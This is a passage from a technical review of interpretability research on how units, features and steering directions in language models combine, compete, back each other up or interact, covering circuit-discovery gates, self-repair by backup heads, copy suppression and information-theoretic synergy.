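All three vectors share a neutral conversation, so anything peculiar to it enters each of them and makes the joint vector easier to reconstruct, even if the hints don't combine in a simple way. These peculiarities also enter the sum of the single-hint vectors twice, which could push the best weights below 1. When the researchers used single-hint vectors from a different conversation, they could reconstruct almost none of the joint vector. The fit therefore depends on details of the particular conversation, possibly the wording of its hints, its neutral version or both.

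The recommendations may be closer to additive than the two-thirds figure suggests, because adding distances overstates the expected joint shift. The researchers also counted films that a language model labelled as stereotypical for a group, and calculated the full four-condition contrast. For the first kind of hint in each pair, the average contrast was −0.0007, and none of the 90 contrasts was significant after correction. For the second kind, three of 90 were significant.

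Even so, hints can compete for space in a list of five films. In five of the six combinations of race and gender in Llama-3-8B, conversations that produced more race-stereotyped films tended to produce fewer gender-stereotyped ones, with correlations from −0.28 to −0.49. The exception was Asian and female, where one film could often count as both. Yan and colleagues don't settle whether the shortfall comes from the part of the activation that the two vectors don't explain, from how later layers use the activation, or from both.

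### Directions for joint personality targets

Researchers can also test whether a joint state splits into parts by first finding a direction for the combination. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* did this with eight tendencies from Carl Jung's theory of personality. The theory is controversial in psychology, but the researchers use it only to define traits they can score. One joint target combines exploring possibilities with checking logic.

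The researchers had three models play more than 2,100 fictional characters and fill in a personality questionnaire as each one. To find a joint direction for two traits, they added each character's scores on both traits and selected the ten highest and ten lowest characters. They then computed the difference between the model's mean activations for the two groups as it answered open questions in character. They found the single-trait directions in the same way. Finally, they scaled each joint direction to length 1, fitted it with a weighted sum of its two single-trait directions, and measured the length of the remainder.

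| Model | Its own two directions | Two unrelated directions | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.38 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.35 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.19 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

The first two columns are averages over 12 joint targets, and the random vector in the last column replaces the joint direction. In Llama, the two matching directions explain about 84% of the joint direction's squared length. Unrelated directions explain roughly 40%, so much of the fit comes from something the personality directions share. Gemma's low figures are partly misleading because, for half its targets, one of the two fitted weights was 0.15 or less, so the joint direction was mostly a copy of one trait's direction.

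We can't take the residual as evidence of a separate joint concept, because with only ten characters at each end, quirks of those characters would leave some residual even if the traits added perfectly. But a character with an extreme score on one trait is also likely to rank high on the sum, so the joint and single directions may share characters, which would make the residual smaller. Computing each joint direction twice, from separate sets of characters, would show how much of the residual is noise.

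The leftover's effect on behaviour is also unknown. In Llama, steering with the joint direction for exploring possibilities and checking logic shifted both questionnaire scores. But the researchers didn't steer with the fitted sum of the two single directions, which might have worked just as well. The size of the leftover may not indicate how much it matters to later layers.

### A decoder with interaction terms

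PolySAE, the SAE variant by Koromilas and colleagues, has extra terms for triples of features as well as pairs:

rebuilt activation = constant + single terms + λ₂ × pair terms + λ₃ × triple terms

A pair term is the product of two features' activities multiplied by a vector for that pair. The λs are learned weights. Storing a separate vector for every pair of 16,384 features would be impractical, so PolySAE builds these vectors from a set of shared patterns, typically 64. In GPT-2 Small, this makes the SAE only about 3% larger.

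The extra terms didn't make reconstruction more accurate. With the standard sparsity method, the error was 0.55 with the extra terms and 0.52 for an ordinary SAE in GPT-2 Small, and 1.65 and 1.59 in Gemma-2-2B. But the individual features became more useful for tasks such as identifying a text's topic or language, where F1, a measure of classification accuracy, rose by about 8% on average. Koromilas and colleagues suggest that the interaction terms absorb variation due to context, which gives each feature a more consistent meaning.

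They also asked GPT-4o-mini to rate 70,000 pairs of features. For each pair, it rated how well the texts in which both features were active matched the combined concept that the two implied. About 12% of pairs scored above 0.9.

In a steering test, the researchers added the directions of two features to GPT-2 Small's activations and checked whether the compound's name became a more likely next word. With "Canada" and "oil", PolySAE's directions made the model name the Keystone XL pipeline, while an ordinary SAE's directions made it name the Trans Mountain pipeline. PolySAE did better than the ordinary SAE for 21 of 27 compounds.

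This test used only the sum of the two single directions, without the pair term, so it is evidence that two directions can produce a compound by plain addition. The researchers would have to steer with and without the pair term to find out whether it contributes anything more.

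## Why does switching off units one at a time give the wrong picture?

Suppose either of two units is enough to produce an answer. Removing one changes nothing because the other still produces it, so a researcher who removes them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Now suppose the answer needs both units. Removing either one prevents it, so each seems responsible for the whole effect, and the separate effects add up to twice the effect of removing both.

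Both mistakes come from testing each unit only while all the others are on. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) show in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* that starting with everything off and switching units on one at a time leads to the opposite mistakes. They combine the two procedures to find connections that either one alone would miss.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen and colleagues describe a circuit by its edges, the connections that carry output from one part (the sender) to another (the receiver). They sort edges by how the receiver combines its inputs. In an AND gate, the receiver needs all its senders; in an OR gate, any one is enough; and in an ADDER gate, each contributes its own amount.

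A toy transformer illustrates this. Two attention heads, A₁ and A₂, feed one receiver. In the AND and OR versions, each head sends a value of 1. In the ADDER version, A₁ sends 1 and A₂ sends 1.5. The AND receiver outputs only the amount by which its input exceeds 1, and the OR receiver caps its output at 1.

| Gate | Both on | Only A₁ on | Only A₂ on | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
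| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

In a real model, researchers usually compare two prompts instead of switching edges on and off. The clean prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with "Alice", so "Mary" is no longer the obvious answer. In noising, researchers run the model on the clean prompt but give one edge the value it has on the corrupted prompt. In denoising, they run the model on the corrupted prompt but give one edge its clean value.

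In the table, noising starts from "both on" and denoising from "both off":

- **AND:** Noising either edge lowers the output from 1 to 0, so noising finds both. Denoising either edge leaves the output at 0 because the other sender is still missing, so denoising finds neither.
- **OR:** Noising either edge leaves the output at 1, so noising finds neither. Denoising either edge raises the output from 0 to 1, so denoising finds both.
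- **ADDER:** Noising the edge from A₁ lowers the output by 1, and denoising it raises the output by 1. For A₂, the change is 1.5 each time. Both procedures find both edges.

Most circuit searches use noising, so they tend to miss one or both edges of an OR gate. A greedy search tests the edges in order and removes each one that seems unimportant before testing the next. In the OR gate, it removes the edge from A₁, which makes the edge from A₂ essential, so the search keeps it. If the search had started with A₂, it would have kept the edge from A₁ instead. Faster searches use gradients to estimate each edge's effect while all the other edges stay in place, so they miss both edges.

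A circuit with half an OR gate can still be faithful, which means that it reproduces the model's behaviour by itself. But it isn't complete, because the behaviour survives when we remove the circuit from the model. The smallest faithful circuit needs every AND edge and one edge from each OR gate. To stop the behaviour, however, we have to remove every OR edge but only one edge from each AND gate. (ADDER edges all count in both cases.)

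### Combining the two procedures

Chen and colleagues run a noising search and a denoising search. They label an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. The two searches have to return about the same number of edges. If noising returned many more, some ADDER edges would be missing from the denoising results and would be mislabeled as AND.

They built one complete circuit by scoring each edge on its combined effect under noising and denoising. They tried this in GPT-2 Small with three search methods and three tasks: the Mary and John task, picking a year later than a given one, and choosing a pronoun such as "themselves" that agrees with its subject. The circuits had between 100 and 5,000 edges.

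Removing the combined circuit damaged the model's performance more than removing a noising-only circuit of the same size. The gap was largest for the gradient-based search, as we would expect, because that search misses OR gates entirely. Searches with different random seeds also agreed more closely under the combined method. But when the circuits ran alone, the combined ones were about as faithful as the noising-only ones, except with the gradient-based search, where they were more faithful. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit is largely theoretical so far.

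They also checked the labels by removing one or two edges into the same receiver. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one OR edge did little, and removing two ADDER edges did much more damage than removing one. The OR result is weak evidence for the labels, because an edge is labeled OR only if noising it seems to do little. The AND result is a better test, because the label doesn't guarantee that a second removal adds no damage.

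On the Mary and John task, the AND gates mostly joined heads with different jobs. For example, some heads need one input that detects a repeated word and another that tracks the previous word. The OR gates mostly joined heads with the same job, which fits the idea that they are interchangeable. ADDER gates had the largest effect on the output. We can't infer from the study how common each gate is, because the greedy search found nearly equal numbers of all three kinds of edge while the other two methods found far fewer OR edges.

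An ADDER label also doesn't mean that the units' effects add. In the earlier example of cooperation, two units each give +2 alone and +6 together. Removing either from the pair loses 4, and switching on either alone gains 2. Both procedures find both units, so they get the ADDER label even though their interaction contrast is +2.

Combining the procedures does not always find every part either. Chen and colleagues assume in their proofs that the receiver feeds the output directly. Suppose instead that an answer needs A₁ plus at least one of A₂ and A₃. In the clean run, removing A₂ changes nothing because A₃ is still there. In the corrupted run, restoring A₂ changes nothing because A₁ is missing. The same is true of A₃, so testing one unit at a time misses both A₂ and A₃ in either run.

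### Backup heads and self-repair

The best-known example of a missed backup comes from the Mary and John task, whose circuit Kevin Wang and colleagues described in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). Three attention heads in GPT-2 Small, the name movers, copy "Mary" to the output. When the researchers removed them, other heads took over much of the copying. The researchers called these heads backup name movers.

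In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how well the backups work. Normally, the logit for "Mary" is 2.57 above the logit for "John". Removing all three name movers lowers this margin by only 11%, to 2.29. But because the heads are redundant, removing the name movers together with the eight known backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each head alone.

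Researchers found another case of such self-repair, the Hydra effect, in the attention layers of a 7-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla. *The Hydra Effect* reported that self-repair also appeared in models trained without dropout, which had been a natural explanation because it randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so rewards having spares. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* added that self-repair occurs on ordinary text of the kind used in training, though the process is noisy.

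A dormant backup is hard to find because, until the main unit fails, it can look exactly like a part that does nothing. Gong and colleagues prove that no score based on measuring each unit separately in the intact model can always distinguish the two. They instead measure the effect of removing each head, once with the name movers present and once with them gone, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. If the removed set is a single unit, the change in a candidate's effect is the interaction contrast with its sign reversed. With a larger set, the change adds up all the interactions between the candidate and that set, without a separate test for every combination.

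This ranking put a known backup above another randomly chosen head 94% of the time. Ranking heads by the effect of removing them from the intact model did so 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. To check that the method doesn't simply respond to damage, the researchers also removed other sets of three heads that disturbed the output about as much. The success rate fell from 94% to 40%, so finding these backups depends on removing the name movers in particular.

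They also tested whether the backups' response helps the model. After removing the name movers, they held the eight known backups at their normal output, which prevented them from responding. The margin fell by a further 0.57. Doing the same to the method's own top eight heads lowered the margin by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads, though the random result varied a lot.

The evidence from other tasks is weaker. In 11 of 12 further cases, the method's ranking agreed with a direct measure of repair, but the average correlation was only about 0.12. In eight other models, adding the method's chosen heads to a circuit worked better than adding random heads, and in five of the eight it also worked better than adding the model's next most obvious candidates.

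### How much of self-repair is real compensation?

Some apparent repair doesn't require any other part to change what it does, because it comes from the model rescaling the activation vector. If removing a head shortens the vector from 10 to 9, rescaling makes every remaining contribution 11% larger, including those that favour the right answer.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* attributed part of self-repair to this rescaling and part to a small number of neurons that normally counteract the removed head. The two studies from 2026 suggest that rescaling is a minor cause in the cases they tested. When Gong and colleagues fixed the rescaling at its normal values, the importance of the known backups still grew about 80% as much. In the true/false task that Ahmad and colleagues studied, rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response.

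Ahmad and colleagues argue that the units behind self-repair respond to the main signal all the time, rather than switching on when it disappears. They describe a unit's contribution to the answer as

contribution = baseline + γλ

where λ is the strength of the main signal. It is 1 in a normal run, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. A unit with a negative γ contributes more as the main signal weakens, so it looks like a backup when someone removes that signal.

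Of the 81 units the researchers could test across four models, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and it was negative for 52 of those. The researchers selected units connected to words such as "true" and "false", so that proportion doesn't describe the models as a whole. When they fitted the lines at three signal strengths and predicted the contributions at two others, the typical error was about 9% of each unit's range. In GPT-2 Small's name circuit, seven of the ten heads their method could test followed the same rule, all with a negative γ. The other heads are a reason to doubt that one rule explains all self-repair.

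Ahmad and colleagues call every unit with a negative γ a counterweight, but such a unit needn't oppose the answer in a normal run. Gong and colleagues found that the known backups' direct contribution to the margin rose from 0.57 to 1.68 when they removed the name movers. If we treat that removal as λ = 0, the baseline is 1.68 and γ is −1.11, even though the backups helped both before and after the removal. Those two values can't show whether the response is gradual, but Gong and colleagues also found that it grew as they removed more of the name movers, which fits a gradual response better than a single switch. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), backup heads also work differently from heads that suppress copying, so a negative γ can come from different mechanisms.

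The result also depends on how a neuron is switched off. Suppose a neuron's activity is 6 on a true statement and 4 on the matching false one, so the midpoint of 5 indicates neither true nor false. Setting the activity to zero puts it 5 below the midpoint, which is a "false" signal five times as strong as the one the false statement normally produces. Zeroing therefore reverses the signal on the true statement and strengthens it on the false one. Replacing the activity with its average over a balanced set of statements comes closer to removing the signal, but that average can still differ from the midpoint for a particular pair. Two studies could therefore "remove" the same neuron in different ways and report different amounts of self-repair.

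GPT-2 Small loses only 0.28 of its margin when the name movers are removed. That is the real effect of removing them, but because of self-repair, it doesn't measure how much they contribute when they are present.

### Three features that are harmless to suppress one at a time

Redundant features can also have different labels. In Qwen3-1.7B, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three SAE features labelled philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder together. All three are much more active when the model answers introspective questions than when it gives practical instructions. Their directions are nearly at right angles, with cosines of −0.02, 0.11 and 0.24.

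The researchers suppressed each feature by subtracting 500 times its unit-length direction at layer 20, where the model's activations have an average length of about 1,577. They used three introspective questions and three practical tasks: a tomato soup recipe, an explanation of a car engine and instructions for changing a tyre. Suppressing any one feature at this strength left the practical answers intact.

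With all three features suppressed together, the model still produced the outline of a recipe but filled it with meaningless entries such as "Vc. 100+". In the engine explanation, it repeated "high-pressure, and high-pressure". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that any one feature can stand in for the others, but that the model needs at least some of them to fill its sentences with sensible content.

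A smaller test that suppressed features in pairs complicates this. Most recipes and tyre instructions stayed readable, which suggests that one remaining feature can be enough for those tasks. But suppressing any pair broke the engine explanation, so that task may need two. Suppressing more features also makes the total intervention larger, so the difference may come from the size of the intervention.

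That is the main weakness of the basic comparison. The three pushes combine into one with a length of 955, nearly twice that of a single push. The researchers therefore compared it with pushes of length 1,000, which stretched and turned the activation vector by about the same amount. They counted replies with meaningless codes where content should be:

| What the researchers changed | Total push | Replies with codes |
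|---|---|---|
| All three features | 955 | 7 of 72 |
| The philosophy feature alone | 1,000 | 1 of 90 |
| Random directions, one at a time | 1,000 | 6 of 2,400 |
| Five other sets of three features | about 955 | 0 of 360 |

The rate was 9.7% for the three features and 0.25% for random directions, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. The true difference may be larger, because when the researchers read the flagged replies, all seven from the three features contained real nonsense, while three of the six from random directions were false alarms, such as "fiscal year (FY)". The other sets of three features also damaged the text. A standard test for loops and very short replies flagged between 8% and 54% of their replies, compared with 4% for the original set. But the other sets never produced these codes, so the result concerns only one kind of damage.

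The comparison with one feature at matched size is less conclusive. The rates are 9.7% and 1.1%, but their confidence intervals overlap. The sample is also very small, with only six prompts, and the recipe and tyre prompts produced six of the seven coded replies. Replies to the same prompt tend to be similar, so the ordinary confidence intervals are probably too narrow.

In Gemma-2-2B, the joint effect was clearest when the researchers strengthened three features instead of suppressing them. Strengthening all three together broke 21 of 36 practical answers, mostly by causing repetition. One soup recipe was titled "Simple and Delicious Humans-I-Can-Handle-Humans Tomato Soup". Strengthening one of the features by the same amount broke none, and random directions matched to the size of the joint push broke 2 of 120. The researchers didn't test the single feature at exactly the size of the joint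 push, but a push about 16% larger broke 14 of 36 answers, so size could account for part of the gap here too.

The results for Llama-3.1-8B were mixed. Suppressing three features together broke 5 of 24 practical answers, while suppressing one at the same strength broke none of 30. But when the push on one feature was as large as the joint push, it broke 3 of 24 and reduced the variety of words just as much. Pushes of that size in random directions broke none of 120, so the choice of direction clearly mattered, but there is little sign that suppressing three features did anything a stronger push on one would not. Strengthening three features together cut the variety of words to 42% of normal, compared with 79% for strengthening one with a push of the same size.

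Even the Qwen result doesn't show that the model uses these three features to write recipes. A fixed push of −500 can drive a barely active feature far below zero, and the damage may come from giving later layers an activation they never normally receive. A better test of whether the model needs these features would be to subtract only what each one contributes to a recipe, first singly, then in pairs and then all together.

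## Which mechanisms compete or cooperate during ordinary processing?

Steering can push a model into states that it never reaches in normal use, and some interactions may exist only in those states. Researchers therefore also look for interactions in unaltered models. They read the weights or record the activity, then test what they find with smaller changes.

### Units that suppress other units

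*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes an early example from InceptionV1, an image classifier. Some of its neurons detect dog heads that face left, and others detect dog heads that face right. The two groups compete through negative weights between them, so evidence for one orientation counts against the other. Both groups also have positive weights to later neurons, which respond to a dog head facing either way.

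By contrast, the inhibition that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku ran one way, from features for known names and answers to the default "can't answer" features.

Researchers can identify a negative connection between two units from the weights. The first unit adds a vector to the activations, and the later unit responds to the dot product of the activations with its own input direction. If the first unit's vector has a negative dot product with that input direction, more activity in the first unit reduces the input to the second.

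An inhibitory connection may have no effect on most inputs. Suppose a neuron outputs its total input if that total is positive, and 0 otherwise, and an inhibitor subtracts 3 from the total. If an image gives the neuron no other input, the neuron outputs 0 with or without the inhibitor. If the image also adds 2, the neuron outputs 0 with the inhibitor and 2 without it. To test the connection, researchers have to remove it on inputs that both excite and inhibit the neuron. These inputs are easy to overlook because the neuron outputs 0 on them.

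*Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) examines maximally tense images in vision models. Negative weights stop the features from responding to these images by mistake, but this doesn't necessarily mean that two concepts are competing. The paper also links these weights to superposition. If two unrelated concepts have overlapping directions, a negative weight may only cancel the false signal that one causes in the other's detector.

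Inhibition can also change where an attention head gets its information. In the Mary and John task, GPT-2 Small uses four "S-inhibition heads". *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) explains that they detect the repeated name, "John", and make the name movers attend to it less, so the name movers copy "Mary" instead. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) rightly calls this role cooperative, since the inhibition helps the name movers produce the correct answer.

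The same paper reports that a fast gradient-based search gave these heads low scores and dropped some of them from the circuit. All four stayed in the circuit when the researchers used the fast search only for a lenient first pass and a slower method for the rest of the selection.

The effect of an inhibition head depends on the task. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) tested a larger GPT-2 model on naming the colour of one object in a list. Replacing the inhibition heads' signal with one from another prompt improved the margin for the correct answer by about 1% to 3%, so the heads had been slightly reducing that margin on this task.

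### A recalled fact against a false statement

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when a prompt contradicts something the model has learned. A typical prompt was "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can copy "Google" from the first sentence or recall "Apple" from training. The researchers tested 10,000 such prompts on GPT-2 Small and another 10,000 on Pythia-6.9B, which has about 60 times as many parameters.

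GPT-2 favoured the false answer over the fact on 96% of prompts. To find the heads responsible, the researchers converted each head's output at the last token into logits and compared its effect on the two answers. Several heads strongly supported the false answer. Two others, 10.7 and 11.10 (layer, then head), accounted for about 70% of the total effect against it. Removing both cut the share of factual answers from 4.13% to 0.65%, but this can't show whether the two heads are redundant without results from removing each one alone.

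Strengthening the same two heads had a larger effect. When the researchers multiplied the heads' attention from the last token to "Google" by 5, the share of factual answers rose from 4% to about 50%. Doing the same to three heads in Pythia raised the share from 30% to about 50%.

When these heads attend more to "Google", the model is more likely to answer "Apple", because the heads lower the logit of the word they attend to. They do little to raise the logit of "Apple" itself. Ortu and colleagues concluded that the correct answer gains mainly because the false one is suppressed.

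### What the replications found

Two studies from 2025 reproduced the main results and then tested how far they extend. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) first found a flaw in Ortu and colleagues' prompts, which were meant to include only facts that each model knew. GPT-2's top prediction was correct for only 5,179 of its 10,000 sentences, so in many of the others the recalled fact may have been too weak to compete. The pattern still held with a corrected set of prompts.

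The researchers also replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?" The table shows GPT-2's answers to both kinds of prompt, before and after the researchers strengthened the two heads by a factor of 5.

| Prompt | Heads | Fact | False answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sentence | Normal | 5% | 95% | 0% |
| Repeated sentence | Strengthened | 45% | 52% | 3% |
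| Question | Normal | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Question | Strengthened | 64% | 4% | 32% |

The "neither" column starts at zero because the researchers had excluded prompts with other answers. The two kinds of prompt also cover somewhat different facts, so the first and third rows aren't exactly comparable. Still, the model copies far less when it isn't prompted to finish the same sentence twice.

In the last row, strengthening the heads almost eliminated the false answer, but the share of factual answers rose by only 14 points. When the model stopped copying the false answer, it usually gave some other word instead of the factual one. We would expect this if the heads suppress copying without helping the model recall anything.

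Head specialisation was much weaker in Llama-3.1-8B. One head strongly supported the false answer, while support for the fact was spread over many heads. Switching off the head that supported the false answer, or strengthening two that supported the fact, raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%. Dotsinski and colleagues say their method may have missed the important heads. The method reads each layer's output as if it were the model's final output, which can be unreliable in larger models. In Llama, it showed almost nothing for the first 15 layers, and about half of each answer's final logit appeared in the last layer.

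In the second study, *Tracing Facts or just Copies*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested what the supposed fact-promoting heads suppress. They changed the first sentence to a true one, such as "iPhone was developed by Apple", and strengthened the heads as before. If the heads suppress only false statements, this should not reduce accuracy. But the share of correct answers in GPT-2 fell below 90% when they multiplied the attention by 5 and below 70% when they multiplied it by 10. In Pythia, it also fell below 70% at a factor of 10, and most of the wrong answers were words like "the" or "also". The heads seem to suppress whatever the model is copying, whether true or false.

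This fits the earlier paper *Copy Suppression*, which described head 10.7 as a suppressor of copied words. Campregher and colleagues also strengthened random heads in the same layers on the original prompts. The model mostly kept giving the false answer at factors up to 10, so the effect depends on which heads they strengthen.

Even the recall in these experiments was partly copying. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the correct answer appeared in the subject's name, as "Honda" does in "Honda Aviator". With the heads scaled by a factor of 10, GPT-2 gave the correct answer on 71% of these prompts. On the other prompts, it gave the correct answer only 23% of the time and neither answer 45% of the time. The gap in correct answers was much smaller in Pythia, which seems to recall more.

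Some heads also have opposite effects on different topics. One head in Pythia made the false answer more likely when the answer was a place, but made the true answer more likely when it was a language. Its average effect over all prompts was close to zero, so a researcher who looked only at averages would probably ignore it.

### Is this competition between mechanisms?

Ortu and colleagues use "competition of mechanisms" to describe how the model's final answer is determined. The replications support a narrower description of what happens inside the model, in which heads that copy a word from the prompt compete directly with heads that suppress the copied word. This suppression makes the recalled answer, "Apple", more likely, but the same heads would suppress "Apple" too if it were the word in the prompt.

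The experiments don't show that recall and copying weaken each other. In GPT-2, the average logits of both answers rose from layer to layer. Suppose recall adds 15 points to "Apple" and copying adds 16 to "Google". The model would answer "Google" even if neither mechanism affected the other, because only one word can come next. To test whether they interact, researchers could strengthen recall alone and check whether the copying heads add less to "Google".

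Changing the wording can change how often the model gives the factual answer, even when the heads are unchanged. Campregher and colleagues rewrote only the first sentence in the form "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google." The share of factual answers in GPT-2 rose from 4% to 22%. With both sentences in the form "Many people know iPhone. It was developed by", the share fell to 0.1%. Results like these make it hard to call either mechanism stronger in general.

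### Features that are active together

In work from a 2024 research programme, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for groups of SAE features that tend to be active on the same token. For each pair of features in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B, they divided the number of tokens on which both were active by the number on which at least one was. They then dropped the weaker links until the features separated into small groups, and left out features with no strong links.

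Many pairs of features were active together less often than independent features would be, and some pairs more often. One group in GPT-2 had a feature for each day of the week and an eighth feature linked to all of them. GPT-2 has separate tokens for "Monday" with and without a space in front, and the eighth feature was active together with the day's own feature when there was no space. Examined without the other features, it looked like a second "Tuesday" feature.

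The researchers conclude that we can understand some features only as part of a group. But their finding isn't quite evidence that the group encodes something that no single feature in it does, because the eighth feature may carry the information about the space by itself, and its usual label may be wrong. Comparing how well that feature alone and all eight together predict whether there is a space would show how much the other seven add.

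A group of features in Gemma-2-2B provides better evidence. The group was active on the word "of" in phrases about quantity, and included one feature for "some of" and another for "all of". Both were active for the quantities in between. The "some of" feature was stronger for "many of" and the "all of" feature was stronger for "almost all of", so the balance between the two indicates the amount. Still, we would predict roughly this from the meaning of each feature.

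Ambiguous words also activated several features at once. GPT-2 had separate features for "how" in a question and "how" expressing degree, as in "how difficult this is". Both activated on phrases like "how I train you", which could be part of a question or a statement. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the mixture represents the model's uncertainty, though it could also reflect the SAE's difficulty in classifying the phrase.

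Most features in these groups still made sense individually, and the groups became smaller and less common in larger dictionaries. This may be because a small dictionary has to describe a red circle with a "red" feature and a "circle" feature, while a larger one has room for a "red circle" feature. If so, some groups reflect the SAE's size rather than how the model works.

Clarke and colleagues didn't steer or ablate the groups, so their results don't show whether the features affect the output together. In Koromilas and colleagues' PolySAE, the strength of a pair term was almost unrelated to how often its two features were active together, which is a reason to doubt that they do.

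### Synergy in information theory

Information theory has its own terms for how two sources combine. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, explain the approach. Suppose we want to predict an outcome from the activity of two units, A and B. The information they provide, in bits, has four parts:

total = redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic

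Redundant information is available from either unit alone, unique information from only one of them, and synergistic information only from the two together. Researchers can measure the total and the amount each unit provides alone, but these three measurements can't determine four unknowns (redundancy, synergy and each unit's unique information), so researchers must also choose a definition of redundancy. A common definition is the smaller of the amounts the two units provide separately.

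The table applies this definition to four simple outcomes. A and B are each on half the time, independently. The last column gives the interaction contrast for comparison.

| Outcome | From A or B alone | From both | Redundant | Synergistic | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if exactly one is on | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| 1 if both are on (AND) | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.50 | +1 |
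| 1 if at least one is on (OR) | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.50 | −1 |
| The number that are on | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |

AND and OR have the same synergy, although their interaction contrasts have opposite signs. The last row is plain addition, which has no interaction, yet it has one bit of synergy because we need to see both units to know the total. So high synergy doesn't mean that one unit raises the effect of the other.

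Units can be synergistic without affecting the model's output. Suppose one head is active when a person has just been mentioned and another is active inside quotation marks. Together they might predict the next word better than their separate predictions would suggest, even if no later part of the model uses either head's output. This is possible because synergy describes only what an observer could learn from the units. To establish that the units cooperate causally, researchers have to change them and see how the model's output changes.

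### Synergy between attention heads

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) measured synergy between pairs of attention heads in several Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. They had each model write 100-token answers to a range of prompts and recorded the length of every head's output vector at each token. For each pair of heads, they calculated how much information the two lengths at one token gave about the two lengths at the next, and how much of it was synergistic or redundant. They then ranked the heads by how far synergy outweighed redundancy across all their pairs.

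Heads in the middle layers had the most synergy, while redundancy dominated in the early and late layers. The same pattern appeared in DeepSeek V2 Lite, where the researchers measured experts (separate feed-forward networks, only some of which process each token) instead of heads. Pythia-1B didn't show the pattern at the start of training but developed it gradually. The researchers compare the pattern to the human brain, where synergy is higher in regions for complex thought than in regions for the senses and movement.

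These measurements ignore the content of a head's output, so a head that writes "Mary" and one that writes "John" look identical if their vectors are equally long. The calculation also predicts the heads' own future activity rather than the model's answer, so two heads could have high synergy without working together on any task.

In the same study, removing heads in order of their synergy ranking changed the model's predictions more than removing them in random order. The researchers also added noise to a quarter of the heads and measured accuracy on competition maths problems. Accuracy fell most when they chose the most synergistic quarter and least when they chose the most redundant quarter.

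Training the more synergistic half of the attention heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by reinforcement learning raised accuracy more than training a random half or the more redundant half. Supervised training on worked solutions showed no such difference.

The interventions are good evidence that the ranking identifies heads that matter, but much weaker evidence that those heads matter because of their synergy. The most synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, whereas a random selection comes from the whole model, so the result might reflect only the importance of the middle layers. Comparing heads from the same layer would help separate the two explanations.

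Redundancy doesn't fully explain the harmless quarter either, because disturbing many heads that back each other up should do damage. If it does little damage, some of those heads may be unimportant for these problems.

Riedl and Rosas, one of whom also worked on the earlier study, call the synergistic heads causally necessary for tasks that combine information. They distinguish detecting synergy from identifying its causal role, and they acknowledge that the results depend on the choice of parts, target, timescale and redundancy measure. But ablating a large group doesn't show how any two of its heads interact. To find out, researchers would have to measure the interaction contrast for high-synergy and low-synergy pairs from the same layers.

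### Pair scores that have to be positive

*A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) treats attention heads as players in a game and scores groups of them. In the general theory, a positive score means synergy and a negative one means conflict. To make the calculation manageable, the paper records only which tokens each head attends to most, and replaces the general score with one based on entropy, a measure of how varied these records are.

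With this simplification, the score for a pair is

H(A) + H(B) − H(A, B)

where H(A) and H(B) are the entropies of the two heads and H(A, B) is their joint entropy. This is the mutual information between the heads, or how much one reveals about the other, and it can never be negative. Bouchaffra acknowledges this. All the pairs therefore had positive scores, but no pair could have shown conflict. A high score is also closer to redundancy than to synergy because it measures what the two heads have in common. The paper itself interprets the high scores in BERT, an older language model, as redundancy.

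Even that interpretation is doubtful. Nearly every pair of heads in BERT's first layer scored 6.215, which is the natural logarithm of 500 and the highest possible score for the 500 maths word problems in the study. Two heads reach this score if each has a different attention pattern on every example, even if the heads are unrelated. Similarly, in a list of 500 people where every passport number and phone number appears only once, either number is enough to find the other.

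Every group of three heads had a negative score, which Bouchaffra interprets as evidence of redundancy, but the same limit could produce these scores. If all the entropies are at the maximum, the formula gives −6.215 for any three heads. The paper's GPT-2 example, −5.403, fits this explanation if one head has an entropy of 5.403 and all the other entropies are at the maximum. Telling real redundancy from this effect would require many more examples or a coarser record of each head's attention.

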